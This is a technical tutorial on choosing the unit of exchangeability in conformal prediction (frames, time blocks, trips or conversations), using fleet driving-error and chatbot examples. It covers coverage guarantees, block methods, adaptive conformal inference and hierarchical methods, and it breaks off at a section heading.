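# Choosing the unit of exchangeability for sequential and clustered AI data

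## What exchangeability is, and what can count as a unit

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for putting an error margin around a predictive model's output, such as a neural network's estimate of the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The user chooses an error rate, say 10%, and the method returns a margin that contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, but the margin will then be wide. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s onwards, and engineers now apply it to image classifiers, text models and the motion planners of self-driving cars.

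The 90% figure assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means roughly that the items could just as well have arrived in any other order. Data from AI systems seldom meet this assumption, because they come as frames within a trip or messages within a conversation, and neighbouring items depend on one another. Someone therefore has to decide whether to treat single frames, stretches of time, whole trips or something else as interchangeable. That decision determines the sample size and what the 90% is a percentage of.

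### Exchangeability, and how a drive fails it

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call random variables $Z_1,\ldots,Z_n$ exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the indices,

$$(Z_1,\ldots,Z_n)\overset{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where the $d$ means that both sides have the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. So do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, which are not independent (a card already on the table cannot turn up again). Exchangeability therefore allows dependence, but only dependence of a very even kind: item 1 must be related to item 2 in exactly the way it is related to item 900.

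Frames from a car's camera are not exchangeable, because reordering them can change the probability of the record. Suppose a car makes two trips and records two frames on each. Suppose also that each trip is rainy or dry with probability one half, independently of the other, and that the weather lasts for the whole trip. The record rain, rain, dry, dry then has probability 1/4. Swapping the two middle frames gives rain, dry, rain, dry, which has probability zero because the weather never changes during a trip. The trips are exchangeable, and swapping them gives dry, dry, rain, rain, which also has probability 1/4.

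In a conversation, a message's position matters as well as which conversation it belongs to. The items of an exchangeable sequence must all have the same distribution, but an opening message differs in kind from a tenth one. Errors can also come in runs, because a chatbot that misreads a request in its first reply is likely to carry the misreading into later replies.

The problem is an old one in statistics. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, illustrate it with children from a sample of classrooms: classmates may resemble one another more than they resemble other children, so the pooled children need not be exchangeable even where the classrooms are. (Their weaker condition, under which classrooms can be reordered and so can the children within each, goes by the name of hierarchical exchangeability.)

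One can test exchangeability by shuffling labels. *To Route or to Adapt? (2026)* studied driving planners in regions they were not trained on. For each planner, it pooled the errors on held-out scenes from the home region with the errors in the target region, shuffled the region labels 10,000 times, and compared the real difference in means with the shuffled differences. The errors failed the test. A larger unit does not fix this kind of failure, because even whole scenes from the two regions are not interchangeable. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because two sets of errors can have similar means and still differ in other ways.

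### Units inside units, and a running example

Driving logs have several nested levels. A frame is one camera image or sensor sweep, a scene is several seconds of consecutive frames, a trip consists of scenes, and one vehicle makes many trips. Messages belong to conversations, and conversations belong to users. An AI agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, produces a log of steps, such as commands and web requests, that together form a run.

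Observations are the smallest recorded items, such as frames, messages and steps. A cluster is a group of observations that may depend on one another, and an episode is a cluster with a beginning and an end in time, such as a trip, a conversation or a run. The unit of exchangeability is the type of item (observation, cluster or episode) that the analyst counts as one draw and assumes can be reordered. Choosing a larger unit usually makes this assumption more plausible but always reduces the sample size.

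Choosing a larger unit can greatly reduce the number of units. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) uses the development set of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The set has 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs from 35 articles. He does not treat even the paragraphs as independent without further justification, because many come from the same article.

The following sections use an example with the same ambiguity. Suppose a fleet operator has recorded 200 trips and sampled 50 frames from each, 10,000 frames in all. It knows the true distance to the nearest road user in every frame and wants to bound the error of its perception model. The sample size could be 10,000 frames or 200 trips.

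### Split conformal prediction

The version of conformal prediction in widest use needs the model to be trained only once. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out as a short recipe, which comes to this:

1. Train the model, and choose a score that measures how badly its output fits the truth, with larger values for worse fits. For a distance estimate, the score can be the absolute error in metres; for a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
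2. Take $n$ units that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute their scores $S_1,\ldots,S_n$.
3. Choose a miss level $\alpha$, the share of new units that may exceed the threshold. Sort the scores and take the one at rank $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score would be at most $\hat q$. For the distance estimate, that is the model's figure plus or minus $\hat q$ metres.

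With 200 units and a miss level of 10%, the rank is $\lceil 201\times 0.9\rceil=\lceil 180.9\rceil=181$, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score.

The proof that this works needs only ranks. Put the new unit's score $S_{n+1}$ together with the $n$ calibration scores. If all $n+1$ are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It lies at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score exactly when its own rank in the combined list is at most $k$. Hence

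$$P(S_{n+1}\le \hat q)=\frac{k}{n+1},$$

which the rounding up keeps at or above $1-\alpha$ and below $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. With 200 units the probability is 181/201, or 90.05%. The $n+1$ in the rank matters: the more obvious choice of the 180th score out of 200 would give 180/201, which is 89.6% and misses the target. The argument uses no property of the model and none of the error distribution, apart from the absence of ties (ties can only raise the coverage). If the new score is not exchangeable with the old ones, though, its rank need not be uniform and the proof stops at its first step.

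### The smallest miss level that n units can support

The rank $k$ has to be at most $n$, since there are only $n$ scores to choose from. That requires $(n+1)(1-\alpha)\le n$, which rearranges to

$$\alpha\ge\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

When the miss level is below $1/(n+1)$, the rank formula gives a rank greater than $n$. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the method returns every possible answer, which is valid but useless. This happens because a new exchangeable score has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the worst of all $n+1$ scores, and the $n$ old scores don't show how much worse it might be. A miss level of one in a thousand therefore needs at least 999 units, and one in a million needs at least 999,999.

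*To Route or to Adapt?* calibrated each planner on 12 scenes at a 10% miss level, which is ordinary but close to the limit for 12 scenes, 1/13 or 7.7%. The rank is $\lceil 13\times 0.9\rceil=12$, so the worst of the twelve scenes sets the threshold. For one planner, the threshold was 67.9 metres, against a mean error of 20.5 metres.

For the fleet operator, the limit is 1/201, about 0.5%, if trips are the units, and 1/10,001, about 0.01%, if frames are. An operator who wants a miss level of 0.1% therefore has a strong reason to count frames. The problem with counting frames is clearest in an idealised model from *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026), in which all observations in a cluster share one score. Here the sorted list of 10,000 frame scores consists of 200 blocks of 50 equal values. The rank for a 0.1% miss level is $\lceil 10{,}001\times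 0.999\rceil=9{,}991$, which falls in the top block, so the threshold is the worst trip's score. A frame from a new trip exceeds it with probability 1/201, so the operator would report a miss level of 0.1% and get about 0.5%. Real frames within a trip are less alike than this, so the shortfall will usually be smaller, but using 10,000 frames in the formula does not prevent it.

### Marginal and realised coverage

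Statisticians call the probability $k/(n+1)$ marginal coverage. It is an average over both which new unit turns up and which calibration set the operator collects. But an operator collects one calibration set and computes one threshold from it. The share of all future units that this threshold covers is the realised coverage, which can be far from the target and which the operator does not observe.

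For independent scores from one continuous distribution, the spread of realised coverage has an exact form. Let $F(s)$ be the share of the population with a score of at most $s$. The realised coverage is then $F(\hat q)$, the population percentile of the threshold. The percentiles of $n$ independent scores behave like $n$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of them. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

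$$\text{realised coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, the marginal coverage again. Its variance, with $p=k/(n+1)$, is $p(1-p)/(n+2)$.

Ramos and colleagues consider 30 calibration scores and a 90% target. The rank is 28, and realised coverage follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution. About 15% of calibration sets give realised coverage below 85%, and about 4% give coverage below 80%, while the marginal guarantee still holds. The formulas give the following for other sample sizes, all at a 10% miss level and for independent scores.

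| Units n | Rank k | Smallest miss level, 1/(n+1) | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance of realised coverage under 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 7.7% | 7.1 points | 14% |
| 30 | 28 | 3.2% | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 200 | 181 | 0.5% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 0.01% | 0.3 points | practically nil |

(Twelve units do slightly better than thirty in the last column only because rounding up lifts their average coverage to 92.3%.)

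Even with 200 independent units, the chance that realised coverage falls short of 90% is about 47%. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization (2026)* describes a stronger guarantee, called a calibration-conditional certificate, that with confidence at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate of the resulting threshold is at most a stated $\epsilon$. The Beta law can be used to choose a threshold that meets this guarantee. With 200 units, taking the 186th smallest score instead of the 181st lowers the chance of realised coverage under 90% from about 47% to about 9%, but it also widens the margin.

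All this requires independent scores, a stronger condition than the rank argument uses. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that under exchangeability alone, realised coverage need not settle near its average. Suppose that only 31 trips exist, and that 30 of them, picked at random, form the calibration set and the last one is the test. Marginal coverage is still 28/31. But once the operator has drawn the 30, only one trip remains to be covered or missed, so realised coverage is either 0 or 1. This problem disappears when the supply of exchangeable units is infinite. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marques that recovers the Beta law for the share of units covered as the test sample grows indefinitely.

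Noonan points out that independent clusters with dependent members do not in general make the pooled scores exchangeable. So even if trips are independent, neither the rank guarantee nor the Beta law follows for the operator's 10,000 frames. If the frames within a trip were independent of each other, the bottom row of the table would apply. If they were identical, Ramos and colleagues' formula for that case would give Beta(181, 20), which is the row for 200 units. Real frames usually fall between these cases, and statisticians describe where with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same variance.

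### Four views of the unit

People who build such guarantees use different units for different reasons. Those who calibrate on a long record use a stretch of time, because dependence fades with distance and ordinary split conformal prediction therefore loses only a little coverage (a 2024 result of Oliveira and colleagues, as summarised by Ramos and colleagues). Lee and colleagues predict a single observation from a new cluster, such as a new child from a classroom outside the study, and require the clusters to be exchangeable. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) and *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) use the whole episode, a driving session or a complete trajectory, because dependence within it can then take any form. Safety engineers who start from the hazard use the unit in which the hazard is counted,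 such as an hour of operation or a demand (one occasion on which a safety function has to act).

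## Using time steps or blocks of time from one long record

Some forecasters have only one record to calibrate on. For example, Ajroldi, Diquigiovanni and colleagues (2022) forecast daily maps of the Black Sea's level in *Conformal Prediction Bands for Two-Dimensional Functional Time Series*. The units must then be single time steps or blocks of consecutive steps from that record.

The argument for using time steps or blocks as the unit is that dependence fades with time. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, but frames half an hour apart may have no more in common than frames from two different drives. If so, distant parts of a record are nearly interchangeable, and most pairs of frames in a long record are distant. Forecasters have often run ordinary split conformal prediction on time series without correcting for dependence and found coverage close to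 the target, which lends the argument some support.

The example in this section is a car that drives for an hour and records 10 frames a second, 36,000 in all. Engineers trained its perception model beforehand on other data.

### Single time steps

In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) set out to explain why the uncorrected method works so well. They first simulated records in which each error was the sum of the latest $t+1$ random shocks, so errors more than $t$ steps apart shared no shocks. With a million simulated records per setting, coverage fell short of the 90% target by an amount that looked proportional to $t/n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration points. Their theorem shows that this pattern holds far more widely.

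The theorem compares two ways of deleting a gap from the record. Take ten frames, $w_1$ to $w_{10}$, where $w_{10}$ is the frame to predict. Dropping frames 3 to 7 leaves

$$(w_1,w_2,\;w_8,w_9,w_{10}).$$

Dropping frames 4 to 8 instead, and moving the end of the record to the front, leaves

$$(w_9,w_{10},\;w_1,w_2,w_3).$$

Both lists are a stretch of two frames followed by a stretch of three, with the test frame last in one list and frame 3 last in the other. Suppose the record is stationary, meaning that a stretch of a given length has the same distribution wherever it occurs, and that frames with a gap of five between them are nearly independent. Then the two lists have nearly the same distribution, so the test frame is related to the other frames in its list in nearly the same way as frame 3 is to the others in its own.

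In general, let $\Delta^0_{k,\tau}$ be the list that ends with the test frame and $\Delta^1_{k,\tau}$ the list that ends with frame $k$, each after the deletion of $\tau$ frames. The switch coefficient is the distance between their distributions,

$$\Psi_{k,\tau}=d_{TV}\big(\Delta^0_{k,\tau},\Delta^1_{k,\tau}\big),$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Write $\bar\Psi_\tau$ for its average over all $n+1$ positions $k$. For a score that depends on one frame at a time, the theorem is

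$$P(\text{test frame covered})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\Big\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau\Big\}.$$

The proof uses only ranks, as in the exchangeable case. If the test score exceeds the threshold, it is among the largest $\alpha(n+1)$ of all $n+1$ scores, and it stays among the largest $\alpha(n+1)$ after $\tau$ other scores are deleted. By the definition of the switch coefficient, the probability of this exceeds the probability that frame $k$ is among the largest $\alpha(n+1)$ of its own shortened list by at most $\Psi_{k,\tau}$. Putting the $\tau$ deleted scores back can push frame $k$ down by at most $\tau$ places, so it is among the largest $\alpha(n+1)+\tau$ of the full record. At most $\alpha(n+1)+\tau$ frames can rank that high, so averaging over $k$ gives a miss probability of at most $\alpha+\tau/(n+1)+\bar\Psi_\tau$.

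Frames are deleted only in the proof, and the operator runs split conformal prediction as usual. If no two scores are equal, a matching upper bound shows that the method also cannot overcover by much.

Switch coefficients are hard to compute for a real record, so Barber and Pananjady connect them to a standard measure of fading. The β-mixing coefficient $\beta(\tau)$ is the total variation distance between two distributions of the past and the future on either side of a gap of $\tau$ steps: the real one, and the one they would have if they were independent. A record is β-mixing if $\beta(\tau)$ falls to zero as the gap grows. For a stationary record the switch coefficient is at most $2\beta(\tau)$, so the loss of coverage is at most

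$$\min_{\tau}\Big\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+2\beta(\tau)\Big\}.$$

A longer gap leaves less dependence but uses up more of the record. Suppose that in the hour-long drive the dependence shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every ten seconds, so that $\beta(\tau)=e^{-\tau/100}$ with $\tau$ in frames. The best gap is then about 658 frames, a little over a minute. The loss is at most 1.8 points from the gap and 0.3 from the remaining dependence, so a 90% target becomes a guarantee of 87.9%.

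Consecutive frames are nearly identical, but the errors on them could be less alike. The theorem requires small switch coefficients only for the scores, and Barber and Pananjady show that computing a single score from each frame can lower the coefficient but never raise it.

The bound is much less reassuring at small miss levels, because the loss is added to $\alpha$ and doesn't shrink with it. For the same hour and a 0.1% miss level, the bound guarantees a miss rate of at most 2.2%. Cutting the loss to 0.1 points would take about 1.1 million frames, or some 30 hours of driving, and the guaranteed miss rate would still be 0.2%. A better proof could not lower the guaranteed loss much. Barber and Pananjady construct stationary series whose loss is at least $(1-\alpha)/4$ times the bound, so with a 2.1-point bound and a 0.1% miss level, such a series can miss about 0.6% of the time.

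In practice, trackers often use the previous $L$ frames, so their scores overlap in time and are not exchangeable even when the frames are. The extra loss of coverage is roughly $L/n$, or 0.06 percentage points for a tracker that looks back two seconds in the hour-long drive. Engineers also often train the model on the first part of the same record, so the calibration frames just after that part resemble the training data more than the test frame does. To handle this, Barber and Pananjady also delete a stretch of calibration scores next to the training data, again only in the proof.

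### The decoupling argument, and what 90% means at a given moment

Oliveira and colleagues (2024) had already proved a guarantee for the same unmodified method, which Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, restate with proofs. They assume that for any threshold chosen from the training data alone, the share of calibration scores below it is within $\varepsilon_{cal}$ of the true share, with probability at least $1-\delta_{cal}$. They also assume decoupling: the test score behaves almost as if it were independent of the training data, so that its probability of falling below such a threshold changes by at most $\varepsilon_{train}$. Then

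$$P(\text{covered})\ge 1-\alpha-\varepsilon_{cal}-\delta_{cal}-\varepsilon_{train}.$$

For β-mixing records, the proof cuts the data into alternating blocks and sets every other block aside. The remaining blocks are nearly independent, so ordinary inequalities for independent averages apply to them. According to Barber and Pananjady, the resulting loss is of order $\sqrt{\tau/n}+2\beta(\tau)$, up to logarithmic factors. For the hour-long drive, this is about 13 points instead of 2.1. The square root arises because the argument has to control the random error of the calibration share in each record. Barber and Pananjady instead bound only the average miss probability, in which thresholds that are too high offset those that are too low.

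The older approach, however, has the advantage of coming closer to a guarantee about realised coverage. If the test frames meet a further condition, it bounds the share of a whole later stretch that one fixed threshold covers, and the bound holds with a stated probability.

Neither result gives 90% at every moment. Ramos and colleagues work through a series in which each score is $a$ times the previous score plus fresh noise, scaled so that each score has a standard normal distribution. Given the calibration record, a threshold $\hat q$ covers the score $\ell$ steps later with probability

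$$\Phi\left(\frac{\hat q-a^{\ell}S_n}{\sqrt{1-a^{2\ell}}}\right),$$

where $S_n$ is the last calibration score and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Take $a=0.9$ and a threshold of 1.28, the true 90th percentile. If the last score was 0, the next frame is covered with probability 99.8%. If the last score was 2, the probability is about 12%, and 25 frames later it is back up to about 87%. The 90% is an average over good and bad spells, and during a bad spell most frames can miss. (Dependence also lowers the effective sample size of the calibration record, which spreads realised coverage more widely around its average.)

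### Blocks of time

An operator may want a margin that holds for the whole next minute, not just the next frame. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, use the block as the unit. They divide a record of length $T$, which includes the stretch to predict, into $K=T/b$ blocks of $b$ consecutive observations. With four blocks A, B, C and D, where D is the future, they compare the record ABCD with its rotations BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The frames inside each block keep their order, and each block still follows its usual neighbour except where the end of the record meets the beginning.

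To decide whether a candidate future $y$ belongs in the prediction set, they fill it into the last block and compute a score $S$ for the last block of each arrangement, for instance its largest error. The p-value of the candidate is the share of arrangements that score at least as badly as the original:

$$\hat p(y)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbf 1\{S(Z^\pi)\ge S(Z)\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the completed record, $Z^\pi$ is a rearranged version and $\Pi$ is the set of rearrangements. The prediction set consists of every candidate with a p-value greater than $\alpha$.

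The guarantee is exact for any model if all rearrangements are equally likely. Exchangeable data meet this condition, but stationary data generally do not, because rotating the blocks ABCD to BCDA puts the last minute of the record directly before the first, and those two minutes were not adjacent in the original.

For dependent data, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove approximate coverage under two conditions. Across the rearrangements, an ideal score, computed with the true errors, must vary much as it does in the population, and the score that the model produces must be close to the ideal one. If the scores differ from these ideals by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, except with probabilities $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, coverage is within

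$$6\delta_1+4\delta_2+2D\big(\delta_2+2\sqrt{\delta_2}\big)+\gamma_1+\gamma_2$$

of the target, where $D$ is an upper limit on the density of the ideal score. The population condition holds for strongly mixing series, a weaker requirement than β-mixing.

Conformal prediction on exchangeable data doesn't need this condition on the model, because there a bad model only widens the prediction sets. Ajroldi and colleagues warn that on a time series a badly wrong model may also damage coverage. Freezing the model before the record starts avoids this problem, since a fixed score can serve as its own ideal and the terms in $\delta_2$ vanish.

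The constants in the proof are far too loose to use in practice. With 60 blocks, the bound exceeds 1 however weak the dependence is, so the result is informative only for very long records.

Blocks can be non-overlapping or overlapping. Non-overlapping rearrangements rotate the record by whole blocks, which gives $K$ rearrangements. Overlapping ones rotate it by any number of steps, which gives $T$. In both cases the proven error bound shrinks as $K$ grows, so the extra rotations make the p-values finer but are not proven to make them more accurate.

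The full procedure can require retraining the model for every candidate and every rearrangement. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore also describe a split version, which trains the model once and permutes only the calibration data. When the model is frozen and the blocks don't overlap, this is split conformal prediction with blocks as the units, and the threshold is the $\lceil K(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score among the $K-1$ past blocks.

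Barber and Pananjady's theorem then applies to the series of block scores and, unlike the approximate-validity bound, gives a usable number. With one-minute blocks in the hour-long drive, deleting one block adds 1/60, or 1.7 points, to the coverage loss. If dependence fades as assumed before, what remains adds another 0.5 points. The total of 2.2 points is nearly the same as the loss for single frames, but the margin now covers a whole minute at once.

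### The length of the blocks

Suppose we want to predict the last minute of the hour. The hour contains 60 one-minute blocks, 59 past and one future. Every p-value counts the original arrangement, so none is below 1/60. At any miss level below 1/60 (about 1.7%), the prediction set therefore contains every possible future. This is the $1/(n+1)$ limit again with $n=59$, even though the record has 36,000 frames.

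| Block length | Blocks in the hour | Smallest p-value | Threshold at a 10% miss level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 0.28% | 324th of 359 past blocks |
| 1 minute | 60 | 1.7% | 54th of 59 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 8.3% | the worst of 11 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 16.7% | infinite |

Overlapping blocks do not always allow smaller p-values, even though 36,000 rotations could in principle give one as small as 1/36,000. Suppose the score of a block is its largest frame error. The frame with the largest error in the future minute belongs to 600 of the rotated windows, so each of them has a score at least as high as the future minute's. The p-value is therefore at least 600/36,000, which is 1/60 again.

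Chernozhukov and colleagues require the block to be at least as long as the stretch being predicted and call equal length a natural choice. Dependence between time steps is a reason to use longer blocks. If a misread road sign spoils the distance estimates for half a minute, neighbouring ten-second blocks will share the error, while neighbouring five-minute blocks mostly will not. But longer blocks leave fewer of them, and an hour of driving split into five-minute blocks is almost too short for a 10% miss level. The block length also changes what is guaranteed, because a margin that holds for 90% of ten-second blocks may hold for a much smaller share of whole minutes.

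If only the next observation matters, long blocks waste calibration scores. Ajroldi and colleagues score only the last position of each rearranged record, so blocks of length $b$ use one in every $b$ calibration scores. With $l$ calibration points, the prediction set is the whole space for any miss level below $b/(l+1)$.

### Simulations of both units

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested their method on records of 100 and 200 observations, with 100 input features and errors whose correlation from one step to the next ranged from 0 to 0.95. Over 2,000 simulations per setting, coverage was very close to the 90% target for a wide range of correlations and fell below it only when the correlation was very high. They used blocks of length one, so the experiment is better evidence for single time steps than for longer blocks.

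Stocker and colleagues compared ordinary split conformal prediction with a version that uses blocks of two or three points. They simulated series of 900 points, used 300 each for training, calibration and testing, and repeated this 50 times per process. On three stationary processes, the ordinary method came very close to 90% coverage, while the block version visibly undercovered on all three.

The simplest process was an easy test for ordinary split conformal prediction, because the forecasting model was an autoregression, which predicts each value from the preceding ones and, on this process, removes nearly all the dependence from the errors. But using blocks should not have done harm on nearly independent errors either, so the shortfall probably comes from how this version builds or ranks its blocks. Stocker and colleagues say only that the block size may need more careful tuning.

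In the fourth process, a simpler test of stationarity, the mean of the series jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the first test point. Coverage fell to about 84% for ordinary split conformal prediction and to between 81% and 84% for the block version. None of the mixing results apply here, because the calibration data didn't include the jump.

### Adjusting the miss level as the record unfolds

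Gibbs and Candès (2021) gave up exchangeability altogether. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, issues a prediction set at a working miss level $\alpha_t$, waits for the true answer, and then updates the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working level, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it slightly.

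The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over $N$ steps the changes sum to $\alpha_{N+1}-\alpha_1$, so

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathrm{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{N+1}}{\gamma N}.$$

The working level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so no miss can occur and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so every step is a miss and the level falls. The last term therefore shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, however the data arise. With a target of 10%, a starting level of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the share of misses over the 36,000 frames is within about 0.5 points of the target. Over 300 steps the same formula allows a deviation of 60 points, which is too loose to be useful.

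In the simulation by Stocker and colleagues, the adaptive method stayed at or near 90% after the jump in the mean, over only 300 test steps. So did an ensemble method that keeps replacing old errors with new ones. They also say that fixed weights favouring recent calibration points restored 90%. This is hard to explain, because by their description every weighted point came before the jump.

The adaptive guarantee controls the long-run share of misses, but misses can still bunch together. Starting from a working level of 10%, the rule above allows 23 misses in a row before the set becomes infinite. At 10 frames a second that is 2.3 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to step into the road, yet those 23 frames are only 0.06% of an hour-long record. A method that returned every possible answer nine times in ten, and no answer the tenth time, would also have the right long-run share.

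The rule also works only if the true answer is available soon after each prediction. A power company that forecasts tomorrow's demand can measure the actual demand a day later. But a car that estimates its distance to a cyclist usually has no sensor that measures the true distance, and it would need the estimate less if it did.

### Features that do not fade

Every method except the adaptive one relies on distant parts of the record being nearly interchangeable with the part to predict. This is clearly true for some features of a drive, because one junction has little to do with another ten minutes later. But the camera, the town and often the weather stay the same throughout the trip, so the dependence they create does not fade within it.

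This does no harm to predictions about the same trip. Suppose again that a trip is either rainy or dry throughout, each with probability 1/2, and that its frames reveal the weather but are otherwise independent. The beginning of the trip then reveals the weather at the end, so $\beta(\tau)$ is 1/2 for every gap and the mixing bound is vacuous. But the frames are exchangeable, and Barber and Pananjady point out that exchangeable data have switch coefficients of zero. Calibrating on the first 50 minutes therefore gives the full 90% coverage for a frame in the last ten.

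It does not give 90% for another trip. Suppose that errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre in dry weather and between 0 and 3 metres in rain, and that the calibration trip is long enough for sampling error not to matter:

- If the calibration trip is dry, the threshold is 0.9 metres. It covers 90% of frames on a new dry trip and 30% on a rainy one, 60% on average.
- If the calibration trip is rainy, the threshold is 2.7 metres. It covers 90% of frames on a new rainy trip and all frames on a dry one, 95% on average.

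Coverage on a new trip averages 77.5% over the two cases. Recording ten hours of the calibration trip instead of one does not change this average, because the extra frames all have the same weather.

A car that drives for years will pass through all kinds of weather, but the gap $\tau$ must then be long enough for the weather to become nearly independent of what it was. If that takes five days, keeping the loss to one point requires a record about a hundred times as long, or 500 days. Over that time the seasons change and engineers update the software, so the record is unlikely to be stationary. The car may also keep the same camera throughout, in which case even a longer record can't show how the model performs with a different one.

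Conversations are too short for these methods. If a chatbot's operator calibrates on 19 messages to predict the twentieth, deleting five of them to create a gap lowers coverage by 25 points.

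## Using trips, users or conversations as units to predict one new observation

An operator who has recorded many trips can calibrate on all of them instead of just one. In the earlier example, errors are spread evenly up to 3 metres on rainy trips and up to 1 metre on dry ones. Suppose that half of a large number of calibration trips were rainy. A threshold of 2.4 metres covers every frame on a dry trip and 80% of the frames on a rainy one, for an average of 90% on new trips. Calibrating on a single trip gave average coverage of 77.5%, however long the trip was.

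The operator needs no assumption about whether or how quickly dependence fades within a trip. The new trip only has to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. The operator can help make this true by drawing calibration trips at random from the fleet's log, but can't randomize the order of minutes within a trip. Random sampling makes the chosen trips exchangeable with the rest of the log, though next winter's trips may still be different. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot operator who has logs from many users and wants to predict something about a user who signs up tomorrow.

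### Hierarchical exchangeability

Let $\tilde Z_k=(Z_{k,1},\ldots,Z_{k,N_k})$ be the $k$-th cluster, with $N_k$ observations, and suppose there are $K$ calibration clusters and one new cluster, number $K+1$. Lee and colleagues call the data hierarchically exchangeable if two conditions hold. Reordering the clusters must leave the joint distribution unchanged,

$$(\tilde Z_1,\ldots,\tilde Z_{K+1})\overset{d}{=}(\tilde Z_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,\tilde Z_{\sigma(K+1)}),$$

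and so must reordering the observations inside any one cluster, given how many it has.

Data of this kind arise if each classroom's distribution of test scores and number of children are drawn at random, and the children's scores are then drawn independently from that distribution. The number of children may depend on the distribution.

The aim is to cover one observation from the new cluster:

$$P\big(s(Z_{K+1,1})\le T\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

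where $s$ is the score and $T$ the threshold. The formula names the first observation of the cluster, but since order within a cluster doesn't matter here, any other would do.

### The four methods of Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas

In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) proposed four ways to predict one new observation from grouped data, typically several measurements on each of many patients. The descriptions below follow Lee and colleagues, who restated all four for split conformal prediction. Engineers fit the model and the score on some trips and calibrate on others. They have to keep each trip whole, because if frames from one trip are used for both fitting and calibration, the calibration errors will be too small for a new trip.

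In the simplest method, subsampling once, the operator keeps one frame chosen at random from each trip. The scores of these frames and of the new frame are exchangeable, so ordinary split conformal prediction applies and coverage is at least $1-\alpha$.

This discards 9,800 of the fleet operator's 10,000 frames, and the threshold depends on which 200 are kept. To measure this effect, Dunn and colleagues took one data set of 100 groups with 100 observations each and built a 90% interval for the same new input 1,000 times. The interval's upper end varied between 1.6 and 3.6.

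Repeated subsampling averages over many such draws. In each draw, a candidate answer gets a p-value, which is the share of scores at least as large as its own:

$$P=\frac{1+\#\{k: s_k\ge s\}}{K+1},$$

where $s$ is the candidate's score and $s_k$ is the score picked from trip $k$. The prediction set consists of the answers whose average p-value exceeds $\alpha$. With 100 draws, the upper end of the interval in the same test varied only between 2.4 and 2.7. An average of valid p-values is in general valid only after doubling, so Dunn and colleagues could prove coverage of only $1-2\alpha$, although in their simulations it was about $1-\alpha$.

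Pooling cumulative distribution functions (CDFs) keeps every frame. For each trip, the operator computes the share of frames with a score of at most $t$, which is the trip's empirical CDF. The operator then averages these shares over all trips and sets the threshold to the smallest $t$ at which the average reaches $1-\alpha$. Dunn and colleagues proved that coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ as the number of trips grows, but gave no guarantee for a fixed number of trips.

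Double conformal applies split conformal prediction twice, each time at half the miss level, and needs clusters of equal size. With 50 frames per trip and a 10% miss level, the operator takes the 49th smallest score in each trip and then the 191st smallest of the 200 results. A miss requires either an unusually bad new trip or a new frame that is unusually bad for its trip, and each has a probability of at most 5%. Adding these probabilities to bound the miss rate at 10% is very cautious. In simulations with a 90% target, Dunn and colleagues found coverage close to 100%. With 200 or more groups, the intervals averaged between 7.8 and 8.6 in length, where about 4.7 would have been enough.

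### Hierarchical conformal prediction

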